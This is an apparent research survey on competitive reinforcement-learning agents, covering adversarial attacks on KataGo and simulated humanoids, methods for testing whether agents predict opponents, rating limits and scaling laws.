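| Attacker | 86% | 1% |

The masked runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, as expected, but it won 99% of games against the attacker. The attacker's body was hardly an obstacle, so the normal runner must have been falling because of how it responded to the attacker's pose.

This counts against the claim that the runner understood its opponent. A runner that understood what blockers can do would know that a body lying out of reach can't stop it, and would keep running. Information about the opponent should never make such a runner play worse, because the runner could ignore it and play as the masked runner did. Bansal's runner had apparently learned responses that suited the blockers it trained with, and those responses failed badly against an opponent that behaved very differently.

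The runner had still learned something useful about its usual opponents. Without information about the ordinary blocker, it lost 78% of games instead of 47%. The same network can make the runner duck under a raised arm and fall over when it sees a contorted body, so a video of it ducking can't show how narrow the skill is.

Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against the attacker, which cut the attacker's win rate to about 10%. But this runner could no longer play well against the ordinary blocker. A second runner, retrained against both, kept most of its skill, though the ordinary blocker's win rate against it rose to 57%. The researchers then trained new attackers against the two retrained runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the first attacker had, but they did so by lying where the runner would trip over them. Retraining the runner had forced the attacker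 to obstruct it physically, which is much closer to ordinary blocking.

### Attacking a superhuman Go program

Bansal's humanoids move worse than people, so their weaknesses might simply reflect a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and a player captures an opponent's group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo combines a network trained by self-play with a search through possible continuations. *Visits* measure how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than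 the best human players.

The attacker started as a random network and first faced an early version of KataGo without search. Once it was winning often enough, the researchers moved it on to later versions and then gave KataGo more search. They also built anticipation into the attacker. It searched before moving and used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so it had to be able to run a copy of KataGo.

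The first successful attack relied on a technicality in the computer scoring rules. KataGo evaluated its position as far ahead and passed, which let the attacker end the game by passing too. The rules gave KataGo no points for territory that still contained enemy stones, so it lost. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing when doing so could change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the protected program, so they trained a new attacker.

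The new attacker builds a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game the researchers analysed, this took more than 100 moves, and KataGo could have saved its stones with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, its estimate can stay high for many moves after its position has become hopeless.

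The problem seems to be the ring itself. Wang and colleagues set up a position with a doomed ring, then swapped the colours of a few stones to break it. The score, the fate of every group and the best next moves stayed the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

### More search, other programs and a human attacker

Searching further ahead helped KataGo but didn't make it safe.

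| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on a powerful home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions where it had its last chance to win, and it chose a losing move every time. But 500,000 visits were enough to find a winning move in eight of ten positions from games against a weaker version of the attacker. The attacker had evidently learned to set traps that were harder for a search to detect.

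This attack took more computing than those on the humanoids, about 14% of the amount used to train KataGo, but the attacker was still not a good Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it had a beginner's ranking. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and even novices beat the attacker, so strategies can beat each other in a circle even when some are superhuman.

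The attack also worked occasionally on programs the attacker had not trained against. The attacker won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, even though its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

People can use the method much more reliably. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 against the strongest program on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He won even after giving it nine extra stones, an advantage with which a professional would be almost certain to beat anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and other people have since used the method against several more programs. He had no computer help during his games, so once someone has found the weakness,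 a person can exploit it without a copy of the program.

### Repairing the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began running 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games even without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved versions, and it won 47% of games against the May version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

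Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

1. *Practice positions.* They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more ring positions.
2. *Repeated attack and defence.* They trained KataGo against an attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.
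3. *A different network.* They trained a new Go program based on a vision transformer. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which build up their picture of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge a large ring.

New attackers beat all three defences at some search budgets.

| Defence | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
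| Practice positions (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions (December 2023 version) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by the same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
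| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. The new attacker in the nine-round test almost always lost at 4,096 visits. But it had used less than 5% of the computing its victim had, and KataGo is already superhuman at far fewer than 512 visits.

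The transformer result shows that this weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes the transformer program as just short of superhuman, so a stronger one might not have the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a likely cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to judge such groups correctly.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, offers a compatible explanation in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*. Rings are rare in self-play, and they vary in size, in what they enclose and in how close each group is to capture. Training therefore includes too few examples of most kinds, and what the program learns from other groups doesn't carry over well enough. An attacker needs to find only one kind that the program misjudges. This would explain why KataGo kept losing to new versions of the attack, even though people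 find them all about equally easy to defend against.

The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones as if it could capture one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which Go forbids. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the repetition rule. The same shape is usually harmless, so he suspects the network learned to treat it as harmless everywhere.

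Over the nine rounds, training attackers to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training defenders against known ones. This gives some hope that training against a large and varied enough collection of attacks could eventually make a program secure. However, all the attackers captured rings, so the defenders had little practice against anything else.

### Where attack and defence stand in 2026

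The latest KataGo version in the attacks published by Tseng and colleagues dates from May 2024. KataGo released another strong network in March 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that the project has also adopted transformers. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, says its new network makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but this claim is about ordinary analysis and doesn't include results for ring attacks. The earlier transformer was vulnerable, but it was weaker and trained differently, so the newer networks need to be tested separately.

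Other researchers are looking for ways to find weaknesses with less computation, which could provide the larger collection of attacks that Tseng and colleagues want. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that searches for starting situations in which an agent fails, without training an attacker. Researchers have applied it to simulated football. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) instead evolve many different strategies for both sides of a game. They choose opponents for the next generation partly by how differently those opponents rank the other side's strategies, so that each one poses a new problem. This produced better and more varied strategies in Pong and two chasing games. The study compares sets of strategies in games much simpler than Go, so it is still unclear whether training on them would protect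 a strong agent.

### Attackers inside the training

Like the later attackers in Go, AlphaStar's exploiters were trained to defeat strong agents, but their targets, the main agents, were still learning. When an exploiter found a weakness, the main agents lost games because of it and could learn to correct it.

The nine rounds of Go training applied the same principle with a single line of attackers, each trained from the one before. AlphaStar's league had two kinds of exploiter, which should have exposed the main agents to a wider range of problems. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a league may be more robust than self-play, though it takes more computing.

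In AlphaStar's comparison runs, plain self-play led to more forgetting, which supports training against a wider range of opponents. But an agent can remember how to beat every old opponent and still lose to a new one. A more direct test would be to freeze two finished agents, one trained with exploiters and one without, and train a new attacker against each with the same amount of compute.

### What average strength is worth

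Every agent short of equilibrium is exploitable, and Wang and colleagues accept that perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go, so it is not surprising that KataGo has a weakness. But its weakness is much larger than that of the coin-tossing attacker in the shooting game, which is exploitable by only 0.05. If the players take each colour equally often, an equilibrium player wins at least half its games on average against any opponent. KataGo won 2.7% of its games against Wang and colleagues' attacker at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability was at least 0.5 − 0.027 = 0.473, out of a maximum of 0.5.

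KataGo is still strong against ordinary opponents. In 2026, it played Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), Shin received two extra stones and more time to give both sides a roughly equal chance. Pelrine, a much weaker player, had beaten a version of KataGo after giving it nine stones, because he knew about the ring.

A high win rate is therefore good evidence of how an agent will do against opponents like those it has beaten, but weak evidence that it has no serious flaw, because opponents trying to play well may never produce the situations that expose one. People had played and studied with KataGo for about three years before Wang's attack, apparently without anyone exploiting the ring. The same caution applies to the footballers and racing drones, because researchers tested their blocking and overtaking mainly against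 opponents that were trying to score or win. Those results are still evidence of useful skills, just as the ordinary blocker's results against the masked runner are evidence that Bansal's runner had useful skills.

All these attacks also depend on a victim that doesn't learn from its defeats. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could update itself during an attack. Littman's critics had made a similar argument about his frozen soccer players. An agent that learned this way might stop losing to the ring after a few games, but Littman's warning about bad habits would still apply.

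## How to test whether an agent anticipates its opponent

When Gleave and colleagues hid the attacker from Bansal's runner, the runner stopped falling over. They learned more about the runner by changing that one input than from its win rate. Few claims about anticipation in football or racing have been tested so directly.

### Three explanations for the same save

Suppose a goalkeeper moves left just before the ball arrives there. It may be reacting to the attacker's current position and velocity, using a rule such as "stay between the ball and the goal". It may have memorised a response to training partners who usually shot left from that spot. Or its network may predict what this attacker will choose, and its policy may act on that prediction.

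All three would look the same on video. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change one thing about the opponent and keep the rest the same.

| What changes | If the agent reacts | If it memorised a response | If it predicts a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | It adjusts | It adjusts well only in familiar arrangements | It adjusts |
| Velocity | It adjusts, if it receives velocity | It adjusts well only at familiar speeds | It adjusts |
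| History, with the same position and velocity | No change | It changes only if the history resembles a familiar opponent's | It changes, even for a new opponent that has shown a habit |
| Intention, with the same position and velocity | No change until the opponent's movement differs | It responds correctly only to familiar opponents' signs | It changes before the movement differs, if something gives the intention away |

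An agent that extrapolates from its opponent's velocity anticipates in a weak sense, because it acts on where the opponent will be. But the same calculation works for a rolling ball, which makes no choices. Predicting an opponent's choices requires more, and the only way to test for it is to change the opponent's history or intention.

Let *x* be the current positions and velocities, and *h* the earlier play. If the agent only reacts, its policy satisfies

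π(*a* | *x*, *h*) = π(*a* | *x*) for every *h*

so two histories that end in the same *x* must lead to the same action probabilities. If they don't, the agent is using history, but it may only have recognised a familiar type of opponent. To rule that out, the researcher needs an opponent with a new habit and enough play for the agent to observe it.

An agent can respond to an opponent's intention only if something observable reveals it. The test therefore needs a cue, such as a turn of the hips, and a control in which the researcher removes that cue. The small humanoid footballer and the two racing drones can't pass this test, whatever they have learned, because they have no memory and don't receive the direction their rival is facing or leaning.

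What an agent should predict also depends on the game. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the opponent's next action is crucial in rock-paper-scissors, while playing chess well also requires reasoning about positions much further ahead. A test that covers only predictions half a second ahead could therefore miss the useful ones.

### Why one rating isn't enough

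A high win rate can't separate prediction from speed or aim. Ratings summarise match results further, and they can misrepresent even who beats whom.

The Elo system, widely used in chess, gives each player one number. As Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, write it, the probability that agent *v* beats agent *w* is

P(*v* beats *w*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*))))

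where *f* is the rating and α sets the scale. Two agents with equal ratings should each win half their games.

Ratings can't predict every favourite among three agents that play rock-paper-scissors with some noise, so that rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each 90% of the time. Rock would have to be rated above scissors, scissors above paper and paper above rock, which is impossible. If every pair plays equally often, the best-fitting ratings are all equal, and the formula predicts a 50% chance of winning for each agent in matches that the favourite wins 90% of the time.

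In one example, Balduzzi and colleagues add a second copy of scissors, which makes the ratings less accurate. Suppose the two copies split their games evenly. Rock now has two opponents it usually beats, so its average win rate rises from 50% to 63%, while paper's falls to 37%. The best-fitting ratings then predict that rock will beat paper about 70% of the time, although neither agent has changed and rock still wins only 10% of their games.

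Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game splits into a transitive part, which ratings can describe, and a cyclic part, in which each agent's wins and losses cancel out on average. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) warns that ratings lose their meaning when they depend on who played whom. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) gives an example in which Elo ranks players incorrectly even without cycles.

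*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that cycles are most common among players of middling skill and rarer among the strongest and weakest, which gives a game the outline of a spinning top. *JiangJun* (2023) reports this pattern in real games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that very long cycles exist. If each player can send *n* bits of information through its moves while either player can still win, some strategies can identify one another and then win or lose according to any prearranged table. The table can include a cycle of about 2ⁿ strategies. In Go, *n* is at least 1,000. Nobody would normally play most of these strategies, so the proof doesn't show that agents will meet such cycles in training.

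In a simplified model, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. A rating based on ordinary games would place KataGo and a novice far apart, but in this model they would have to share a layer, because KataGo usually loses to an attacker that a novice can beat.

### Set pieces and small samples

In a set piece, the researcher controls what changes. The humanoid footballer's interception test varied the opponent's position. To test for prediction instead, a researcher could have attackers begin with identical run-ups and then shoot left or right according to a habit they had shown earlier. The researcher would record which way the defender was moving just before the run-ups diverged.

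Such a test needs many trials. If the defender chose correctly in 60 of 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval would run from just under 50% to about 70%, so the defender could still be guessing.

The footballer moved to block in 10 of 10 trials. When every trial succeeds, the lower end *p* of the usual two-sided 95% interval solves

*p*ⁿ = 0.025

For *n* = 10, this gives *p* = 0.025^(1/10), or about 69%, so the footballer's true success rate could be well below 100%. The footballer would have needed 72 successes in a row to raise the lower bound to 95%.

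The comparison with the 10 control trials, in which the footballer never made the detour, is much stronger evidence. If the opponent's position had made no difference, the chance of all 10 detours falling in the first group would be 1 in 184,756. A small test can therefore show that an agent responds to its opponent's position, even if it can't accurately measure how often.

Real drone races had even smaller samples. If a drone wins 2 of 3 races and *p* is its true probability of winning, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for *p* solves 3*p*² − 2*p*³ = 0.025, and the upper limit solves 1 − *p*³ = 0.025. The interval runs from about 9% to 99%.

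These intervals also apply only to the policy the researchers tested. More trials with the same network can't show whether another training run would produce the same behaviour.

### Counting tactics in a tower-defence game

A count of how often a tactic occurs is better evidence than a striking video, but it depends on how the tactic is defined and what the count is compared with. In *Co-Evolving Complexity*, Hill (2025) trained an attacker and four defenders in a game with ten lanes. The attacker creates units that advance down the lanes, and the defenders move sideways and shoot. The defenders earn rewards for surviving and destroying units, and the attacker for winning quickly.

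After 500 games of training, Hill counted four tactics. The table gives the percentage of games in which each one occurred at least once.

| Tactic | What counts | Trained together | Both random | Trained against a random opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading | No two defenders share a lane for five steps | 92.6% | 0.8% | 13.2% |
| Focusing | At least three defenders share a lane for two steps | 81.4% | 0.5% | 9.3% |
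| Flanking | The attacker creates units near both edges within two steps | 94.0% | 10.3% | 13.7% |
| Tandem | A new unit enters the same lane as one created a step earlier | 98.2% | 6.7% | 21.2% |

Hill concludes that the agents learned specific and effective tactics. Trained attackers flanked 38 times as often per game as random attackers, but only about 9 times as often per step. Games between trained agents lasted 83 steps on average, compared with 19 for random agents, which gave each tactic more time to occur.

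The definitions are a bigger problem. Hill describes a tandem as a tough unit shielding a dangerous one, but the count ignores the units' types. An attacker that created one unit per step in a random lane would produce about 8.2 tandems in 83 steps. It would flank about 6.6 times, counting only units created on consecutive steps. The trained attacker averaged 8.01 tandems and 4.85 flanking moves.

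The attacker may therefore have learned to create units more often without learning where to put them. Its reward penalised trying to create units it lacked the resources for, and a random attacker probably did this often. Hill doesn't report how often either attacker created units, so we can't confirm or rule out this explanation from the counts.

The definition of spreading has a similar weakness, because four defenders standing still in separate lanes would count as spreading. Four defenders placed at random would all be in different lanes about half the time, so the random team's rate of 0.8% is surprisingly low. It may reflect where the defenders start.

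Agents trained against random opponents are a more useful comparison. Defenders trained this way survived for 216 steps against a random attacker but seldom spread out or focused. Training against a learning opponent therefore changed the defenders' behaviour, although the counts don't show that they were responding to particular threats. Comparing how often they spread out when units approach on both sides and on only one would test for such responses more directly.

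### Maps of the critic

The maps of predicted reward for the footballer and the racing drones describe their critics, not their policies. A critic can value the right positions without predicting the current opponent's choice. Unless it receives the opponent's identity, as the footballer's critic did, it estimates an average over its training opponents, so it can assign a high value to covering the left simply because most of them shot left.

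### From reading a plan to changing it

Probes can show that a network contains information about the future, but the network may not use it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats probes as evidence that information is present, and interventions on internal activity as evidence that behaviour depends on it.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) combined both methods to study an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning and had no explicit model of the game to search.

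The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that received only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate, as they should if the network kept improving its plan during the wait.

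Bush and colleagues then changed the plan. They built puzzles with a short route and a long route, and the agent normally took the short one. To change its plan for a square, they added the probe's vector *w* for a different prediction to the network's activity *g* there:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*

Researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for a direction that led onto the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they also added random vectors of similar size.

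| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors' success rates varied greatly between sets, so the differences between layers are less certain than the overall result. The experiment is still much stronger evidence of planning than a probe alone, because changing what the probe read also changed what the agent did. But Sokoban has no opponent, so the plan covers only the agent's own actions and their effects on the boxes.

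In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without the program's usual search. They selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. In each puzzle, the network makes a move, the opponent replies, and the network moves again.

The researchers replaced the network's activity on one square with activity from a slightly altered position. When they did this on the square where the network's own second move would land, the probability it gave the correct first move fell sharply. On average, the effect would lower a probability of 50% to about 13%. A probe also identified that second move with 92% accuracy.

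Changing the square of the opponent's reply had a smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may usually have been obvious, or that removing the opponent's best reply left the first move just as good. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network looks ahead to its own later move, but much weaker evidence that it represents the opponent's choice. Even when a network looks ahead, this may not determine its move, since *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override look-ahead.

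A closer equivalent with opponents comes from a study of language models, which hadn't learned by competing with one another in these games. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), models played repeated two-choice games against an opponent that chose between its actions with fixed probabilities. The researchers could estimate those probabilities by using probes on the models' internal activity. They then shifted that activity toward a different belief about the opponent.

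The shift moved the models' choices toward those they would make against such an opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In a poker game, the result for one model was close to chance. In the two-choice games, playing the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the models' own play in about 95% of games. The models had useful information about their opponents but mostly failed to use it, and a probe alone would not have revealed that failure.

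The same experiment would work on a goalkeeper. Researchers could train a probe to predict the shot's direction, add its vector for "left" while the attacker prepares to shoot right, and see whether the goalkeeper moves left. They should also let play continue afterwards. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a changed action alters the history on which later decisions depend, so testing a single decision can miss the effect on the game.

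### Opponents from other training runs

Cross-play is the most direct way to detect memorised responses to familiar partners. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced a measure called *joint policy correlation* in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They repeat the same training several times with different random seeds, then pair the first player from each run with the second player from every run. They put the results in a grid, with pairs that trained together on the diagonal.

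If *D* is the average reward on the diagonal and *O* the average elsewhere, the proportional loss from playing with strangers is

*R* = (*D* − *O*) / *D*

The researchers tested this in laser tag, where players earn a point for tagging each other. On a small map, pairs that had trained together earned 30.44 points between them and mixed pairs earned 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On the map with the largest effect, the loss was 71.7%. In an apple-collecting game, the loss was only 0.3%, presumably because players didn't need to coordinate. Training against a mixture of policies reduced the two laser-tag losses to 5.5% and 15.0%.

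This version of the measure adds the two players' rewards, so it doesn't work in a zero-sum game, where the sum is always zero. Researchers could instead compare how often attackers score against their own training partners and against defenders from other runs. If they score more often against the unfamiliar defenders, their training partners probably relied on the attackers' habits, and if they score less often, the attackers probably relied on their partners' habits. The two effects can cancel out, so a difference of zero doesn't rule out memorisation.

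An agent can do well in cross-play, where it faces agents from other training runs, just by reacting to their moves or because every run produced the same habits. Good results make it less likely that the agent memorised its training partners, but they don't show that it predicts its opponents' choices.

Training a best response against a frozen agent measures how exploitable that agent is, but an agent can be hard to exploit without predicting anything, like the equilibrium defender in the shooting game. The test is more informative about prediction when the defender has memory and the attacker keeps winning by repeating one move, because the defender is then not using its opponent's history effectively.

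### Which tests the earlier agents faced

The tests in the table's "passed" column vary greatly in strength, and an agent can pass many of them without predicting its opponent's choice. The penalty goalkeeper comes closest to passing the test of intention, but its designers built the predictor into it.

| Agent | Passed | Failed or did poorly | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid soccer players | Minimax-Q won over a third of games against trained challengers | Q-learning won none | A test of prediction |
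| Simulated wrestlers and runners | The runner did better when it could detect its usual blocker | Trained attackers; some opponents from other runs | Whether the goalkeeper commits before the kick |
| Hide-and-seek agents | Measurements of moved and locked objects, with the early phases repeated in later studies | Only weak transfer to new tasks | Hiders against seekers that never learned to use ramps |
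| Capture-the-flag agents | Matches against people; probes of the game's state | Professional testers on a fixed map | Changing internal activity |
| Simulated humanoid footballers | Response to moved players; probes of future facts | Passing test only slightly above chance | Changing only an opponent's velocity |
| Small humanoid footballer | Interception set piece | No clear failure against an opponent | An opponent that chooses where to shoot |
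| Penalty goalkeeper | Predicting the side chosen by a kicker | A late change of direction on real robots | A kicker with new habits |
| Two-drone racers | Flying differently against live and crashed rivals | Real races against an unfamiliar, weaker rival | Moving the follower during an apparent block |
| Net-carrying drones | Catching unfamiliar evaders | No clear failure in cross-play | An evader that ignores the boundary |
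| GT Sophy | Taking different lines in traffic and alone | Waiting for a rival about to serve a penalty | A count of blocks |
| Four-drone racers | Races against copies and differently trained drones | No sign of blocking in the critic's map | Rivals with identical motion but different habits |
| KataGo | Ordinary games at a superhuman level | Trained attackers | Learned prediction separate from its built-in search |

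## How predictable trained competitors are

The tests in the previous section ask how well an agent predicts its opponent. People who build these agents, or share a road with them, also need to predict the agent. That involves four separate questions:

1. Can designers foresee which tactics training will produce?
2. Does the finished agent behave consistently in familiar conditions?
3. Can anyone foretell how it will behave against opponents it has never met?
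4. Can its opponent predict what it will do next?

An agent can be predictable in some respects but not others. The Go program KataGo beats ordinary opponents very consistently, but its developers didn't foresee that it would lose to opponents who surround and capture a ring-shaped group of its stones.

### Unpredictable to an opponent, predictable to an observer

In the shooting game, the equilibrium attacker chooses at random, shooting left 5/12 of the time. A defender who always expects a shot to the right guesses correctly 7 times out of 12 but concedes no fewer goals. Good play in this game therefore requires the attacker to be unpredictable from one shot to the next.

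An observer can still predict the attacker's play over many shots without knowing where any single shot will go. Out of 1,200 shots, about 500 will go left, with a standard deviation of √(1,200 × 5/12 × 7/12), or about 17. The count will be between 466 and 534 about 95% of the time. The observer can also predict the number of goals.

Some games don't reward randomness. In Connect Four, both players see the whole board and take turns, so a perfect player can make the same move every time it reaches a position. An opponent who knows that move in advance gains nothing. In such games, predictability is dangerous only when the player also has a flaw, which the opponent can then exploit repeatedly.

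Researchers sometimes have to add randomness just to test an agent. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, studied AlphaZero, a method that trains a network by self-play and uses it to guide a search through possible moves. They point out that two such agents would otherwise play the identical game every time they met. They therefore made the probability of each move proportional to

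(number of times the search tried the move)^(1/*T*)

with *T* = 0.25. If the search tries one move 200 times and another 100 times, the agent picks the first with probability 16/17, or 94%. This was enough to keep repeated games to roughly 5% or less.

### Playing strength follows a law, but tactics don't

Neumann and Gros wanted to know how much stronger an agent becomes with a larger network or more computing. They trained agents of many sizes, six times each, on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to get five in a row on a board whose quarters they rotate. Each agent *i* has a strength γᵢ, defined so that its expected score against agent *j* is

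γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Strength grew as a power of the number of network parameters *N*, and also as a power of the training compute *C*:

γ ∝ *N*^α_N  and  γ ∝ *C*^α_C

The first relation holds for agents trained until they stop improving, and the second for agents whose network size suits their compute budget.

| Exponent | Connect Four | Pentago | Oware |
|---|---|---|---|
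| Network size (α_N) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Training compute (α_C) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

With an exponent of 0.88, an agent whose network is twice as large as its opponent's should score 1/(1 + 0.5^0.88), or about 0.65 per game. One with a network ten times as large should score 0.88. An agent with ten times the compute should score 0.78.

In Connect Four and Pentago, the trend continued until the agents played close to perfectly. Neumann and Gros also rated the Connect Four agents using only games that involved players built from a program that solves the game, and found almost the same exponent. The regular growth therefore isn't an artefact of rating the agents against one another.

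This predictability has limits. In Oware, a board game in which players capture seeds, the largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones. Neumann and Gros at first suspected the format of the network's input. Two years later, their paper *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reported the same reversal in Checkers and proposed a different cause. Both games remove pieces from play, so many games end in the same few nearly empty positions. The larger Oware networks became better at these endings and worse at openings, which matter more. The largest network's error on openings fell early in training and then rose again, as if it had forgotten what it had learned. But removing late positions from the training data didn't fix the problem, so the explanation is incomplete. Neumann and Gros say that reinforcement learning still lacks a full model of scaling.

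Even where the law holds, it predicts how often a larger agent will win but not which tactics it will use. OpenAI had no comparable law to predict that its hiders would start building shelters after 25 million games, or that its seekers would later exploit the physics to ride on boxes. Designers can reason that blocking will help under certain rules, as it did in Littman's grid soccer, but they can't yet calculate whether or when agents will learn it in a given training run.

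How often a situation arises in training is the closest thing to a forecast of where an agent will make mistakes, though it can't show what those mistakes will be. Neumann and Gros found that the *n*th most common position in AlphaZero's games occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/*n*^α, where α is between about 0.8 and 1. With α = 1, the thousandth most common position occurs a thousandth as often as the most common one. The agents predicted results best in the most common positions and worse in rarer ones, even though the rarer Connect Four positions were easier for a conventional solver. This suggests that an agent's worst mistakes will come in situations that its training seldom produced, however simple they look to a person. KataGo's trouble with rings fits this pattern.

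### How identical learners take different roles

Predicting tactics is hard even in a tiny game between two identical learners. *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves* (Reddi and Vinnicombe, 2025) describes two agents trained to cross a 64-by-64 grid. In one version they start face to face, and in the other their paths cross at right angles. Each agent receives a reward for reaching the opposite edge, a large penalty for a collision or for leaving the grid on the wrong side, and a small penalty for every step.

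Although the starting positions are symmetric, one agent learned to go straight to its target, and the other learned to step aside or wait. Whichever agent found the reward first became the one that went straight.

The roles last because of the payoffs. Let *r*_s be the reward for going straight without a collision, *r*_a the reward for avoiding and *r*_d the reward for a collision, with *r*_s > *r*_a > *r*_d. An agent's best response is to avoid an opponent that always goes straight and to go straight against one that always avoids, so either assignment of the roles is a Nash equilibrium.

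The game also has an equilibrium in which both agents behave alike. Each goes straight with probability

*p* = (*r*_s − *r*_a) / (*r*_s − *r*_d)

Suppose the rewards are 10, 8 and −90. Then *p* is 2%, and each agent averages 8. But this balance is fragile. If one agent happens to go straight 3% of the time, the other does better by always avoiding, and the first then does better by always going straight. A small early difference therefore grows until the agents have opposite roles. (In ordinary driving, a rule such as "give way to the right" settles the matter before anyone has to learn it.)

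A designer could have predicted from these payoffs that the agents would take opposite roles, but not which agent would take which. Reddi and Vinnicombe don't report how many times they repeated the training, so it is unclear how reliably the roles appear or whether one starting position has an advantage.

Because each training run settles arbitrarily which agent goes straight and which avoids, an agent that looks reliable with its own partner can fail with an agent from another run. If each run assigns the two roles at random with equal odds, a quarter of the mixed pairs will contain two agents that go straight and collide. Another quarter will contain two that avoid, which may waste time.

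### What an equilibrium would guarantee

For a two-player zero-sum game, there is in principle a way to be safe against strangers without predicting them. If π* is an equilibrium policy and *v* is the value of the game, then

(average result of π* against σ) ≥ *v* for every opponent σ

The guarantee holds even if the opponent is new, bizarre or trained specifically to win. It covers only the average result, so the agent could still lose a particular game or behave in ways its designers dislike. It also applies only to the game as modelled, so a drone with an equilibrium policy for a simulator would have no guarantee in real flight.

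Trained networks rarely come with this guarantee. Training has to stop at some point, and the deployed network at best approximates an equilibrium policy. If its exploitability is ε, its guaranteed average falls to *v* − ε. That would still be useful if ε were known to be small, but in a large game a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on ε, because an attack that gains 0.05 doesn't rule out another that gains 0.4.

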